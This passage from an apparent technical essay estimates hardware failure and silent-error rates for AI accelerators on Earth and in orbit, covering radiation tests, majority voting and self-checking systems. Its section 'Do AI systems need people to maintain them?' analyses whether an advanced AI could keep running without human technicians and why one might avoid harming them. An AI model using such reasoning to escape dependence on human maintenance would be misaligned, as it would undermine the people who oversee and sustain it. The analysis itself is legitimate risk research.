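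A rack needs 64 working GPUs, so it can lose four trays but not five. If repairs stopped, the fifth tray would fail after about four months, assuming the model's failure rate and spares that fail as often as the rest. A real rack would last longer because an automatic reset fixes some failures. But the spares are meant to cover a repair that takes a day, and they would not last for years.

### Faults that never call for a spare

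The model's detection time of 60 seconds is realistic for a GPU that crashes, but silent errors don't trigger a replacement. If the operator noticed the faulty GPU after 30 days, a spare could take over within minutes, but the system would have saved about 10,000 checkpoints by then, and any saved after the first error could be corrupted. The spare could also have an undetected fault, because an idle GPU does no work that would expose one.

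Repairs can fail unnoticed too. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates a cluster in which a few bad servers fail much more often than the rest, and nobody can identify them in advance. A failed server first goes through automatic testing and repair, and a technician takes over if that doesn't work. In the paper's example settings, the automatic repair takes 30 minutes and the manual one three days. Either repair can be recorded as successful and the server returned to use with the fault still there, and the software sometimes identifies the wrong server as faulty. Meta says diagnosis is hard because AI chips provide little data about their own condition and because a network problem can look like a fault in some other component.

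An operator can deal with failed repairs by counting each server's failures and retiring servers that fail too often. But this count misses a server that miscalculates silently, because its errors aren't recorded as failures.

### Google's radiation tests

Several companies want to run AI in orbit, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight. Google's Project Suncatcher would use groups of satellites that carry its TPU chips. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) note that technicians replace failed TPUs by hand on Earth, but that this is impractical in space. They say the simplest solution is to include extra chips.

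They also tested how a TPU and its host server withstand radiation by putting them in a proton beam. They expect a chip in orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, to absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The last column of the table converts their results into time in orbit.

| Event in the proton beam | Average dose per event | Time between events in orbit |
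|---|---|---|
| Silent error on a TPU running a language-model type of workload | 17 rad | 41 days |
| TPU memory error that ECC could not repair | 44 rad | 107 days |
| Crash caused by the host server's memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years |
| Crash caused by the host server's processor | 450 rad | 3 years |
| Crash of the TPU system | 5,000 rad | 33 years |

The TPU's main memory showed no irregularities until 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose, and one chip passed all the other tests up to 15,000 rad.

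Errors are the bigger concern. Silent errors in the TPU were 2.6 times as common as memory errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair. On the ground, silent errors seem to be less common than these memory errors, judging by the rough comparison between memory errors on the Delta supercomputer and silent errors in the Llama 3 run. Radiation plausibly shifts the balance because most of the silent errors came from the TPU's logic circuits and small on-chip memories, which ECC on the main memory doesn't protect.

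SpaceX uses some radiation-resistant chips in its Starlink satellites. The 2026 paper *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* rules such chips out for AI because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. It suggests using ECC or detecting errors and recovering from them. Given Google's results, detection would have to handle most of the errors.

At Google's rate, a chip running a deployed model and giving one answer per second would make about one silent error in three million answers. Google considers this probably acceptable, but says the effect on training needs more study. A cluster of 10,000 TPUs in orbit would make about ten silent errors an hour. If each training step took 20 seconds, about one step in 18 would contain an error. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of the same size on Earth has one incident every eight days, though one incident can include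 many errors.

In the LLM-PRISM simulations, errors damaged the model when they occurred in at least one step in 20. This may not hold for larger clusters, because the faulty GPU was one of only 16, and averaging over 10,000 chips would dilute an error much more.

Radiation errors are usually transient, so repeating the calculation gives the right answer, but some persist. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), a small image classifier in a proton beam gave 39 inputs in a row a label that matched none of its ten test images. It kept running at normal speed, so nothing looked wrong from outside. The test doesn't show which component was responsible. A particle could cause this by changing stored data or settings, which the machine would keep using until something reloaded them. Until then, repeating a calculation would give the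 same wrong answer, as it would on a machine with a lasting defect.

Google's test also does not measure ordinary wear. The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad per minute, so a chip could receive its five-year dose in 45 seconds to about six hours. That is far too short for the slow changes in transistors and wires that may have damaged some of ByteDance's GPUs.

### What the chips in orbit can show so far

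Google launched a prototype satellite with four TPUs on October 1, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month, one of the TPUs had produced its first AI response in orbit (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The start-up Starcloud has had an NVIDIA H100 in orbit since November 2025. In August 2026 it raised another $250 million at a $2.3 billion valuation (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*).

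Much larger systems are on the way. NVIDIA has worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin platform for space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The redesigned system has 72 GPUs and should launch in 2027, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Neither Google nor Starcloud appears to have published error rates from orbit yet. Even these few chips could provide useful data on the effects of radiation. If the beam tests are right, four TPUs running continuously should make about 35 silent errors a year. Google could check this within months by using the chips to run calculations with known answers.

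We can learn almost nothing about lasting defects from computers in orbit. Starcloud's H100 could have run for about 9,500 hours by early December 2026. Even if it had worked perfectly throughout, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that such a chip becomes defective less than once in about 3,200 hours. ByteDance's rate is far lower, at one defect in 2.7 million hours.

### Sealed servers on the seabed

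An undersea test provides better evidence that computers can run without technicians. In 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick sank a sealed steel cylinder with 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and raised it two years later. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land.

Microsoft suspected that it had helped to fill the cylinder with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than air, and to have nobody inside to jostle the parts. People who replace broken parts can also damage working ones.

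However, Natick used ordinary servers rather than GPUs under heavy load, and Microsoft counted servers that visibly failed. Nitrogen protects connectors and circuit boards from corrosion, but it wouldn't repair a chip's manufacturing flaws or stop wear inside the chip. A satellite also lacks the sea's steady cooling.

### Defects that build up without repair

ByteDance found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, which runs for 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, would gain about 33 silently defective GPUs annually. If nobody removed any, the fleet would have about 160 after five years, compared with about three at any time if an operator replaced each one within a month.

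If each copy of a model ran on eight GPUs, the fleet would have 1,250 copies. After five years, 1.6% of the GPUs would be defective, but about 12% of the copies would be running on at least one defective GPU, which is enough to spoil a copy's work.

The estimate depends heavily on how the rate changes with age:

| Assumption | Defective GPUs after five years |
|---|---|
| ByteDance's rate stays constant | 160 |
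| Testing before the start halves the rate | 80 |
| Aging doubles the rate every year | 1,000 |

Testing GPUs before launch should help, because some fail early. Of the defective GPUs that ByteDance first detected after deployment, a third showed up in the first two months. An operator could run the real workload on the ground for two months and launch only the GPUs that pass. Wear could still create new defects in later years, which ByteDance's figures don't cover.

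Visible failures would remove more capacity than silent defects. In the Llama 3 run, a faulty GPU interrupted training once per 143,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would have about 600 such failures a year, almost 20 times the number of new silent defects. But software can stop using a GPU that has visibly failed, while a silently defective one keeps producing wrong results.

### Majority voting

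One way to live with defective chips is to run each calculation on three of them and accept the answer that at least two agree on. Take a yes/no decision, and suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two copies are. There are three possible pairs, and both members of a pair are wrong with probability p<sup>2</sup>, so

chance of a wrong majority = 3p<sup>2</sup> − 2p<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3p<sup>2</sup>

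(The small correction keeps cases where all three are wrong from being counted more than once.) If p is one in 1,000, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. The chance is lower still for longer answers, because two faulty chips would rarely produce exactly the same wrong text. The system would instead get three different answers and could try again.

Voting among three copies needs three times as many chips, and in orbit also three times the power and cooling. Running two copies, and a third only if the first two disagree, takes little more than twice the computation of a single copy. Carmakers' lockstep processors run only two copies, because a car can switch to a safe state when the copies disagree.

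The method of Park and colleagues runs every operation twice, yet it slowed training by only 3% to 14%. It relies on calculations that training repeats anyway but a deployed model doesn't. Other checks, such as ByteDance's row sums, take less computation but catch only some errors. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Tremodeux, Benoit and colleagues, 2026) compares such partial checks with replication for long iterative computations, where the aim is to minimize the expected cost per iteration.

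Voting also loses much of its value if nobody replaces a bad copy. Suppose one of the three chips develops a defect that makes it wrong every time. The majority is then wrong whenever either of the other two makes a mistake, which has a probability of about 2p. If p is one in 1,000, the error rate rises from three in a million to 2,000 in a million, twice that of a single healthy chip. The system has to detect that the same chip is repeatedly outvoted and switch to a spare. Once the spares run out, using one good chip is more reliable than keeping the bad one in the vote.

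Shared defects are harder to deal with. Suppose 1% of each chip's errors come from a design flaw that all three chips have. All three then give the same wrong answer ten times in a million, and that answer wins the vote. This would happen more than three times as often as independent errors produce a wrong majority.

Engineers often place copies far apart to make them more independent. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, mentions spreading copies across racks or zones. This protects against a local failure, such as a loss of power, but not against a flaw shared by every chip of the same design. Using three different types of chip would help protect against such a flaw, but healthy chips of different types often round differently, so the system would need slower software such as RepOps to compare their results exactly.

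### Do AI systems need people to maintain them?

According to one argument, an advanced AI system can't do without people, because its chips wear out and people diagnose the faults, replace the parts and run the factories that make new ones. A system that planned ahead would therefore have a practical reason not to harm these people, and one that lost their support would gradually stop working.

How quickly a fleet shrinks without repairs depends on which failures are permanent. If every tray failure in Meta's model were permanent, half the trays would be gone after about 19 months. If only GPUs were lost permanently, at the rate that faulty GPUs interrupted the Llama 3 run, losing half would take about 11 years. Both figures assume a constant failure rate. The fleet does depend on repairs, but the effects of going without them would build up over months or years rather than days, and a fleet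 that had lost half its chips could still run a model on the other half.

Software and robots could take over the maintenance. Software already does part of it. In clusters like those Pattabiraman and colleagues simulate, automatic tests and repairs come first, and people handle only what those don't fix. ByteDance's SDCHUNTER can trace a silent error to one GPU in under an hour. Swapping a tray is also a fairly predictable task for a robot, because trays in a rack have the same shape and fit the same slots.

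But the robots would need maintenance and new trays to install, and making advanced chips takes far more than swapping them. So the reply seems strongest for repairs inside a data center with a good stock of parts, and weakest for the factories. Dependence on technicians could end well before dependence on the rest of the supply chain.

### What checks the checker

Automatic maintenance is also vulnerable because the software that looks for defective chips itself runs on chips. At Alibaba, a faulty processor miscalculated the checksums that were supposed to reveal errors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) points out that radiation or aging can corrupt drivers, the operating system and the decisions of the scheduler, which assigns work to machines. Such corruption could cause the system to send work to a chip it had already retired, or to lose the record that the chip had failed.

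A checker's false alarms can also take healthy GPUs out of service. Suppose a checker tests 10,000 GPUs every month and wrongly fails one healthy GPU in 1,000. It would retire about 120 healthy GPUs a year, compared with 33 that become defective. An engineer on Earth can examine the retired GPUs and put the good ones back, but an unattended system loses them unless its software tests them again.

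The checker could wait to retire a GPU until it fails two tests in a row. If false alarms are independent, this would cut them to about one every eight years. But a GPU whose defect shows up in one test out of ten would fail two in a row only 1% of the time, so it could stay in service for years. Many of ByteDance's defective GPUs had defects at least this intermittent.

One way to test the checker is to give it errors on purpose. If it receives 152 as the answer to 12 × 12 and raises no alarm, it is faulty. The test only covers errors that someone thought to include, and the program that runs it could also be faulty. Adding more checkers never removes this problem completely, but each one makes an unnoticed error less likely if it fails independently of the others.

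Designers can make the last checker very simple. Comparing three results takes almost no computing compared with running a model, so a small radiation-resistant chip could do it, even one far too slow to run the model. *AI Infrastructure in Space* similarly recommends deciding which functions need such hardened parts and using ordinary chips with checks around them for the rest. A simple comparison can't catch an error that all the copies share.

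People can't repair a satellite's chips, but they can still check them. The satellite could send down short hashes of some of its results, and an operator on Earth could repeat those calculations on a healthy chip of the same type. A system with no outside help would need its own reference, such as a few chips kept off most of the time so that they wear slowly. It would need at least two, because if its only reference chip disagreed with a chip in regular use, there would be no way to tell which one was wrong.
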